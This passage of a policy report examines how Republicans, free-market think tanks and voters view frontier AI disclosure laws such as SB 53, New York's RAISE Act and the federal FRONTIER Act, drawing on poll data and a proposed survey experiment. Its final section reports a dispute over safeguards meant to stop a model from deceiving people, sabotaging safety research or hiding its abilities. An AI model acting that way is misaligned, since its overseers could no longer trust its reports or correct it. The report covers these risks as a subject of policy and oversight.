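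This is one of the few cases in which a free-market body publicly opposed a Republican's frontier AI bill. It is weak evidence about disclosure alone, because the bill also included audits and the center criticised it together with HB 4667. Lightner had introduced that bill alongside it, and it would have created new felonies and mandatory prison sentences for criminal uses of AI.

Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported support from both parties soon after HB 4668 was introduced. A House committee approved the bill on 11 September 2025, and a week later the House sent it to another committee. The legislative tracker Legiplex shows no floor vote after that. Some Republicans were therefore willing to advance even an audit requirement, but the House did not treat the bill as urgent.

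### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which considers SB 53 too weak, prefers the New York bill because it required a developer's safety protocols to be reasonable. Legislators who voted for it therefore supported a safety standard as well as disclosure. The version the think tank CSIS compared with other frontier AI laws had no whistleblower protection.

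Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders. The amendments brought the text closer to SB 53 and cut the highest penalty for a first violation to $1 million. New York thus moved from a safety standard towards disclosure, as California had, but only after the legislature had passed the bill, so the softer text cannot explain any Republican votes for it.

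The description "bipartisan" is also weak evidence about Republican opinion. As in California, Democrats had enough seats to pass the bill alone, so Republicans risked little by voting for or against it.

Outside critics of the RAISE Act objected partly to its being a state law. Perault and Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz had used it as their main example of a rule that states should leave to Congress. The underlying argument, given in a Lawfare article, is that developers don't train a separate version of a model for each state, so a state that changes how a model is trained changes the product for the whole country. This argument is weaker against a duty to publish, which doesn't change the model.

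In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that legislators from both parties in states such as Illinois and Michigan were introducing bills that included outside audits. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315. But Democrats control the state, so the law's passage is little evidence of what Republicans will accept when they hold power.

### Whistleblower protection in Congress

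Whistleblower protection, one part of the disclosure package, has been introduced in Congress as a separate bill. Objections to state regulation cannot apply to it because it is federal. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two Republican co-sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democratic co-sponsors, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, were to lead the House version, according to MeriTalk.

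The bill would protect current and former employees who report safety failures in developing, deploying or using AI, whereas SB 53 protects only certain safety staff. According to Whistleblower Network News, an employee punished for reporting a failure could complain to the Labor Department, go to federal court, and win reinstatement and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights.

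A strict defender of freedom of contract would object to that last rule more than to anything in a safety policy, but three Republican senators supported it. In a statement published by the Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025), Grassley said that whistleblowers help Congress keep up with a fast-moving industry. He based his case on legislative oversight rather than on a theory of fraud, and Hawley in particular is better known for attacking large technology companies than for defending free markets. Obernolte's support is more telling because he has also led the effort to limit state AI laws.

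LegisLetter's *S. 1792* records no action on the bill after the Senate referred it to Louisiana Republican Bill Cassidy's committee in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written to Cassidy in favour of the bill, but only one of the 12 Republicans on his committee had co-sponsored it by about mid-2026. The other 11 may have opposed it or had other priorities.

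### From a moratorium to an exchange

The first big attempt at preemption offered nothing in return for the loss of state laws and imposed no disclosure duty on developers. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, such a bill needs only 51 votes in the Senate instead of the 60 that most bills need in practice.

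In the *New York Times* in June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state laws for a decade, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests, because the vote came only after a compromise between two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, had collapsed. The vote also does not measure support for disclosure, since the Senate was not voting on a disclosure rule.

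In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Yet the order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The administration was therefore at least willing to consider disclosure rules run by a federal agency.

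Proposals in Congress have since attached more and more federal duties to preemption. Dean Ball's 2025 bill was an early, simple version that paired a published safety framework with a three-year limit on new state laws.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would owe |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Nothing |
| Ball's bill, 2025 | New AI laws, for three years | A published safety framework |
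| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at developing AI models, for three years | Disclosure, risk reduction and regular audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Disclosure, audits and, for the largest developers, continuous outside assessment |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI laws of a scope still under negotiation | A duty of care, with a federal power to block models |

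Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have had to reduce and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

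Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. Trahan wrote that she was persuaded by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually capable of cyberattacks. To win her support, Obernolte had to agree to more than disclosure.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add to SB 53

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them as sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), uses SB 53's computing threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk, but adds much of what California had removed from its own bills.

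| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers that, over 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development |
| What the framework must contain | Ten topics, with no minimum standard | Minimum requirements set by a new Commerce Department official |
| Outside checks | None | An annual audit; the largest developers must also hire a licensed assessor |
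| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if someone dies or is hurt | Reportable in any case |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict one that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Highest penalty for breaking the framework rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, in some jobs | No provision |

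The federal bill's daily penalty could make fines much larger than under SB 53. The company in the earlier example, with $600 million in annual revenue, promised four weeks of outside testing and did one. If it had also spent $1 billion on AI over three years, the federal bill would require it to have a framework. If a court found that it had broken that framework for 30 days, the penalty could reach $30 million, or about 18 days of its revenue, compared with 15 hours under SB 53.

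The federal thresholds would also cover companies that California exempts from its heavier duties. A startup that had spent $1 billion and earned only $60 million in three years would need a framework and an annual audit. Critics who fear that regulation protects established companies have more reason to worry about the federal bill than about SB 53.

In return, developers would get a legal process for emergencies as well as a single national rule. A provisional order stopping a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to the courts. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. The Institute for Law & AI argues that without such a process, the government might use powers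 never designed for AI and treat the company unfairly. A critic who distrusts government could accept a limited emergency power for that reason.

States could also no longer impose their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as the targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, laws that protect children and rules on how people use AI.

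Under that division, an ordinary state fraud law would survive because it applies to every business, but a state's frontier disclosure law would be preempted. A Republican who wants preemption can therefore leave fraud to the states and still insist that Congress should regulate disclosure about frontier models. The child-protection plans in Utah's bill would probably have been allowed, but its public-safety plans would have been overridden.

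### Who accepted the exchange and who refused it

Several people at think tanks sympathetic to free markets have welcomed the federal bills. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball's think tank, called the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. He liked that the bill leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute and assigns licensed private organisations to judge the largest developers' frameworks. Milton Friedman mentioned similar private testing bodies, but their customers could choose whether to pay for a test, and the bill would not give the largest developers that choice.

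In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, a commentary for the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, Steidler praised the June draft as perhaps the most consequential action Congress had ever taken on AI. He too cited Mythos as the reason to legislate. Both he and King backed proposals that included outside checks, and neither was defending disclosure as the most that a free market could tolerate.

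Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said the FRONTIER Act would create a uniform national standard and keep regulation from undermining American innovation, which fits the complaint about a patchwork of laws. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that a policy on such an important technology would last only if both parties wrote it. The bill is the best evidence that some Republicans objected to who made the rules and would accept disclosure requirements, and more, from Congress.

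Many others opposed the June draft, for opposite reasons. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reports, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected to freezing state protections. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also counted industry groups among the opponents. Democrats and unions wanted to keep state laws that often require disclosure, so this opposition does not show a general objection to it.

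The White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Days before the House draft appeared in June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day government review. In September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued on television that companies were responsible for making AI safe, as Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29*. Politico took him to mean that it was not a job for Congress.

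The bills were federal, so this position cannot be an objection to state laws alone. But neither Johnson nor the White House was responding to a federal bill limited to disclosure. By 2026 the leading proposals also included audits and powers to stop a model, so Republicans could oppose them without saying whether they would accept a federal SB 53. They would have had to answer that question in a vote on Ball's bill, but Congress has not voted on it or any similar bill.

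In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The duty of care revives the central idea of SB 1047. Preemption had become important enough to its supporters that negotiators could seriously discuss accepting in return the kind of rule that the 2024 critics had fought.

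### Anthropic's move beyond disclosure

Anthropic's position has changed in the same direction. In September 2025, it endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of technical mandates. In June 2026, it said it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Quartz (2026). It also said Congress should not preempt existing state rules without passing a law at least as demanding as Anthropic's own proposal.

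A confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October put that proposal into legal language. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws.

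The sharpest criticism came from people who wanted stricter regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Limiting the government's emergency power to listed risks protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it also stops officials from acting on a serious risk that isn't listed.

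Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy team, replied that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that the text did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company also said it would revise the bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people read a draft bill as a statement of what its author is asking for. Most advocates of AI safety had backed a law with no audits a year earlier, but many of them attacked this bill even though it included outside evaluators.

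Amodei went further again on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five elements that federal legislation should contain:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors
- wider control over the pace of frontier development

He pointed to SB 53 when explaining the first. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit. Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development.

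In about 14 months, SB 53's most prominent corporate supporter went from favoring disclosure as a better alternative to mandates to listing it as the first of several mandates. This supports the critics who called SB 53 a first step, but it doesn't show that the law caused the change. Amodei attributed the change to AI overtaking human abilities in one field after another and to everything happening faster.

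Amodei also described a way for good practices to spread without any law. When job candidates chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why, and those companies usually became more interested in the practice. He compared this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The effect also resembles Grossman and Milgrom's account of voluntary disclosure, with employees in place of buyers. But Amodei thought competition also pushed companies to do less on safety, and he no longer considered their voluntary choices sufficient.

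Conservatives have shown little enthusiasm. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Like the leaders' statements in September, this reaction was to a plan far stricter than disclosure. Free-market critics could accept Amodei's first principle and reject the other four, but few have said whether they do.

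Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to push for legislation that Republicans have largely not pursued. Any bill not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will have less need to give up state laws to get a bill through Congress, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

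## What surveys and message experiments show

Pollsters can ask about disclosure by itself, while votes on SB 53 and similar bills show how legislators reacted to a whole package. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, large majorities of both parties favoured disclosure, but Republicans were about as likely to favour compulsory testing and outside review. None of the surveys published separate results for people who believe in free markets, so they test the claim about free-market critics only indirectly.

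### Disclosure and stricter rules in the same poll

Polls differ in wording and sample, so comparing answers within one poll is the best way to see whether people prefer disclosure to stricter rules. The polling firm Verasight came closest to doing this when it asked 1,690 adults on 18–19 June 2026 about three rules for the most powerful AI systems: making companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing", requiring an independent review before release, and letting the federal government block a system that poses a risk. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 88 percent of Republicans supported disclosure, 87 percent supported independent review, and 80 percent supported the power to block a release, which is the closest of the three to a licence.

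Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 55 percent of all adults strongly supported disclosure, 53 percent review, and 45 percent the power to block. Verasight's totals are high partly because its results for these questions include no "not sure" answers, so people without a view probably had to pick a side.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives people a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking what they think. In July and August 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults about AI that makes important decisions in fields such as health care and banking. The program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 84 percent of Republicans wanted such systems to pass a government test before use, and 77 percent wanted companies to give the government a summary of their training data. This counts against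 the idea that Republicans find disclosure the easiest rule to accept, although the survey question concerned a summary of training data that the public would not see, rather than a safety policy.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which Time describes as a nonprofit that advocates caution, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10–11 June 2026. It gave them arguments for and against Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill and a bill requiring safety tests before release. According to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 70 percent of Republicans supported the whistleblower bill and 72 percent supported the testing bill.

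| Poll | Rule | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verasight | Publish safety-test results | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Verasight | Independent review before release | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Verasight | Federal power to block a risky system | 81% | 83% | 80% |
| Program for Public Consultation | Tell the government about training data | 74% | 76% | 77% |
| Program for Public Consultation | Government audits | 78% | 78% | 82% |
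| Program for Public Consultation | Pass a government test before use | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| AI Policy Institute | Protect whistleblowers | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| AI Policy Institute | Safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |

None of these polls asked people to choose between a disclosure-only law and a stricter one, so they don't show which people prefer. AIPI came close when it asked voters to choose between standards that companies write and check themselves and standards that the federal government sets and checks. Republicans preferred the government's standards by 61 to 25 percent. The company-led option resembles SB 53, which lets developers choose their own standards, but it left out the duty to publish them and the state's power to enforce them.

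Other questions about stricter rules gave similar results. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stricter rules than SB 53, polled Republican voters in May 2026. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71 percent wanted compulsory testing, 17 percent wanted voluntary testing and 12 percent wanted models released without testing. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that in an earlier AIPI poll, 74 percent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats chose safety requirements combined with approval from a government board before release. Such approval would effectively be a licence.

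The sponsors' interests are a reason for some caution. The AI Policy Institute claimed in a chart heading in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that every oversight measure it tested had the support of more than 65 percent of Republicans. But in its own figures, 61 percent of Republicans supported government-led standards and 49 percent supported shared international standards. However, Verasight and the Maryland programme, which do not campaign for AI safety laws, found even higher Republican support for strict rules.

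### Whistleblowers, safety plans and CalCompute

The best poll of Californians on these subjects took place while SB 53 was before the legislature. YouGov interviewed 1,601 adults between 27 June and 24 July 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment's California office, with a grant from Omidyar Network, which later praised SB 53. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 84 percent of Republicans and 86 percent of Democrats supported protecting technology workers who speak out about illegal uses of AI. Seventy-one percent of Democrats were "strongly" in favour, compared with 56 percent of Republicans.

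The question covered only breaches of the law, so it did not test SB 53's protection for employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

Klaus and colleagues also asked whether government should make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, and 77 percent agreed. But the question combined the main duty of SB 1047 with something close to the main duty of SB 53, so the answers cannot show which one people wanted.

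CalCompute divided the parties more than whistleblower protection did. Most Democrats (56 percent) supported a public computing cluster, while a plurality of Republicans (42 percent) opposed it. A Republican legislator who disliked SB 53 because of CalCompute would therefore have had some support among Republican voters.

None of these polls asked about incident reports.

### Polls on particular bills

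No published poll appears to have asked about SB 53 by name. Pollsters did ask about SB 1047, and the results depended heavily on who wrote the question. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill, agreed on wording that included arguments from both sides. Their poll of California voters found 62 percent in support and 25 percent opposed, with 53 percent of Republicans in favour (*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*). The California Chamber of Commerce, which was fighting the bill, publicised a poll in which opponents outnumbered supporters among likely voters.

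The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) later asked Californians about changes Anthropic had proposed to make SB 1047 less strict. Its *Poll* reports that 65 percent of Californians, including 57 percent of Republicans, supported the bill as it stood, and that most did not want a less aggressive one. If those answers are reliable, many Republican voters did not share the objections that led Senator Wiener to write a milder bill.

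New York's RAISE Act drew wider support, with 82 percent of Republicans in favour in a May 2025 survey of 1,002 registered voters (Shelter, 2025, *NEW POLL*). Matthew Shelter, who runs the firm that conducted the poll, published the results as sponsored content. He described the act as a requirement to test models for catastrophic risks and did not mention publishing safety policies. If voters saw a similar description, their answers are weak evidence of their views on disclosure.

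Massachusetts pollsters had a similar difficulty in July 2026. Three quarters of voters favoured AI rules in an economic development bill, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026), but the bill combined published safety frameworks with a commission that would consider outside audits.

### Preemption

More Republican voters oppose blocking state AI regulation than support it, although Republican leaders in Washington have tried to block it. In May 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,022 voters about the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that Republicans opposed the moratorium by 50 to 31 percent.

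Support for preemption changes with the options a poll offers. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults in spring 2026 whether the federal government should block state AI laws, 31 percent said yes, 40 percent said no and 30 percent were unsure. AIPI's survey included a middle option, under which states could regulate until Congress acted. Among Republicans, 20 percent chose an outright bar on state rules, 47 percent chose the middle option and 20 percent would let states set their own rules.

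AIPI presented this as opposition to preemption. But people who want states to act until Congress does might accept a federal law that replaces the state ones, as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned against their draft, polled voters in Obernolte's district and reported that 56 percent opposed his efforts to "weaken" California's laws on catastrophic AI risk. If the poll question used that word, its wording encouraged respondents to say they were opposed.

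### Party and free-market belief

Party is a weak guide to free-market belief among voters, as it is among legislators. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic survey of seven countries, looked at ideology more directly. It found that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI, though people who thought AI was very risky were more supportive. But a general measure of ideology can miss views on economic liberty, because a person can be conservative about the family and still want the state to control business.

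Another group of academics found that 54 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats wanted strict AI regulation. Party made no significant difference once the academics accounted for ideology, education and other traits, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. That result is weak evidence about libertarians, because adjusting for ideology may have removed any difference due to libertarian views.

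People who worry about AI may also worry about government. In a February 2026 poll by FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, 72 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI, and the same share were at least somewhat concerned about government regulation. FIRE published the two totals separately, so it is unclear how many people held both views, and those are the people a disclosure law would have to win over.

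### Experiments on arguments

To learn whether an argument changes minds, researchers must show different arguments to randomly chosen groups and keep the policy the same. Most polls do not do this. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a report for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, describes a survey in which voters read anonymous quotations about AI. Only 35 percent agreed with David Sacks's call to clear away "red tape", and 21 percent disagreed. The survey measured how many people agreed with each quotation, not whether reading it changed their view of any law.

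Verasight ran an experiment on a different policy, a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. It told a random half of respondents that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent. Republican support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it. If about a third of each half were Republicans, the margin of error on that difference would be almost 10 points, so the 11-point drop is barely statistically significant. Still, it suggests that Wiener's name or Anthropic's endorsement could matter to Republicans as much as any argument about fraud. Endorsements by AI companies may not help much with anyone, since only 9 percent of respondents in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) thought that companies' proposals for AI rules were mainly meant to protect the public.

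The best-known research on fitting arguments to an audience is Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's work on what they call moral reframing, which means defending a policy with the audience's values instead of one's own. In a 2013 experiment they presented environmental protection as a matter of purity, with images of filth and contamination, and the usual gap between liberals and conservatives on the issue largely disappeared. In 2015 they found that purity arguments made conservatives more favourable to universal health care, and that fairness arguments made liberals more favourable to military spending.

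Later results are encouraging but uneven. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) summarises the research as showing that a moral argument can persuade opponents or entrench the views of people who already agree. In 2014, Martin Day and colleagues found that such arguments entrenched views on both sides but persuaded only conservatives. In 2023, Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer tested about 4,100 people in two experiments, one of them preregistered (the researchers had committed to their analysis in advance). They found that a candidate with left-wing economic policies won more support from conservatives by appealing to patriotism, family and tradition.

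Effects in this field are usually a fraction of a point on a rating scale, which is hard to convert into a number of extra supporters for a bill. In 59 experiments on political advertising with about 34,000 people, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found that an advertisement changed vote choice by less than one percentage point on average. Few people have firm opinions about frontier AI bills, so an argument might move them more than an advertisement moves voters in a presidential race.

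These experiments mostly used values that divide conservatives from liberals, such as purity and loyalty. Libertarians differ from both groups. In a 2012 study of almost 12,000 self-described libertarians, Ravi Iyer and colleagues found that they valued individual liberty above all and cared less than others about every other moral principle. An argument that persuades religious conservatives may therefore fail with libertarians.

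No published experiment appears to have tested an anti-fraud or consumer-information argument for an AI law on people with free-market beliefs. Advocates who say the comparison with fraud persuades such people are relying on theory and a few individual cases.

### A test of the fraud argument

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would first score people on economic liberty, using questions like those Iyer and colleagues developed. They should do this several days earlier, because answering questions about free markets could change how people react to a regulation. They would then randomly assign each person to one of three groups:

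- a safety group, which reads that the law would help prevent AI from contributing to mass deaths
- a fraud group, which reads that the law would stop companies from deceiving people about the dangers of their products
- a control group, which reads no argument

Everyone would read the same short description of the bill, saying that large developers must publish and follow a safety policy, report serious incidents and not punish whistleblowers. The description should not name any politician, party or company, given the effect of Sanders's name. It should also leave out CalCompute. Researchers would then ask people whether they supported the bill, whether they preferred it to no law, and whether they preferred it to a law requiring safety tests. The last two questions would distinguish people who want the bill from those who only dislike it less than the alternative.

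The main comparison would be between the fraud and safety groups among people with high scores for economic liberty. Suppose that half of the safety group supports the bill and researchers want to detect a rise to 55 percent in the fraud group. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

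Three groups would need about 4,700 free-market respondents in total. If researchers counted the top third of scorers as free-market, they would have to recruit about 14,000 people. Each group would need only about 1,250 free-market respondents if support starts at 70 percent, the Republican figure for whistleblower protection in AIPI's poll, but support among people chosen for their free-market beliefs may well start lower.

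Adjusting the sample to match the population would increase the number of people needed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a "design effect" of 1.67 for its mid-2026 AI survey, meaning it needed 67 percent more people to be as precise as a simple random sample. At that rate, each group would need about 2,600 people. If the true effect were two points, each group would need about 9,800 before any adjustment.

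Ordinary polls are far too small for this purpose. AIPI's June sample had about 339 Republicans. If AIPI had split them between two arguments, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 15 points or more.

A five-point rise would not show whether the fraud argument appeals especially to free-market believers, because the argument might work equally well on everyone. To detect a five-point difference in its effect on the two groups, researchers would need about 3,100 free-market believers and 3,100 other people for each argument. They would also need another group to test the consumer-information argument. A further round should show people the opponents' reply that the law compels speech, since supporters of a real bill always face opposing arguments.

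### Why voters may not predict think tanks or legislators

In Verasight's national poll, 88 percent of Republicans supported publishing safety-test results, but only 20 percent of the Republicans in the California Assembly voted for SB 53. The questions and populations differ, but the gap is too large to ignore. Ball told Politico that "Republican voters by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best (*Poll*, 2026).

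Voters answer a one-sentence question with no consequences for themselves, while legislators vote on a full bill after hearing from the companies that would have to obey it, and may fear a White House that opposes it. Legislators may also misjudge what their voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed state politicians in 2012 and 2014 and found that they, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were.

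Many voters also have no settled opinion. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a disputed model was safe, 56 percent said they did not know enough about the dispute. These people could change their minds once party leaders took sides.

Think tank scholars differ from most voters because they have worked out their principles and apply them to new cases. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most voters lack such a connected belief system. A voter can favour small government in general and still want the state to test AI models. A Cato scholar who did the same would have to explain it to colleagues and donors, and might also know objections that a voter has never heard, about compelled speech and the slide towards licensing.

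Researchers would have difficulty repeating the proposed experiment on the people whose views matter most, state legislators and free-market scholars. The United States has only about 7,400 state legislators of all parties and fewer free-market scholars, and researchers cannot make either group answer a survey. For these groups, interviews and written positions will remain better evidence than polls.

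## What the first year of SB 53 has shown

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By early December, California was not known to have fined anyone under it. A watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it several times, and state officials had decided that the year's best-known AI incident fell outside its reporting rule.

The few free-market groups that approved of SB 53 made their approval conditional on its results. The Reason Foundation wanted reports that helped the state respond to risks, and feared "routine filings and formal checklists". In October 2026, after that summer's incidents became public, the American Enterprise Institute still called mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

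### What developers published

Developers post their SB 53 documents on their own websites, and the act creates no public register, so nobody can easily check who has complied. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that the act's heavier duties apply to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. xAI had a framework ready when the law took effect. OpenAI did not publish the framework it wrote for regulators until May 2026, more than four months later. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

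OpenAI already had a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It described the new document as applying relevant parts of its existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations". The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has sections on responding to incidents, reporting them to outsiders and changing the framework.

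SB 53 may not be the reason for these additions. OpenAI's four categories match the four main risks in the European Union's code of practice for AI. One of those is harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include.

The transparency reports changed even less, because existing system cards can satisfy the law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised. OpenAI kept publishing system cards, and in 2026 it still based their risk ratings on its Preparedness Framework.

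The new documents are the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. On the default quarterly schedule, five to eight companies would have had to send 15 to 24 summaries in total by early October. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contain useful warnings or the "bureaucratic sludge" that the Reason Foundation feared.

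Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act with a set of AI principles and concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions", with no verified compliance. The analysis appeared in January, so it judged the statute rather than companies' conduct under it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but added precautions such as automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

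The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had left out a different set of safeguards. As Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework called for special protection when a model posed a high cybersecurity risk, to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put this protection in place before the release.

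OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI gave this interpretation in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

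The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the newer model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

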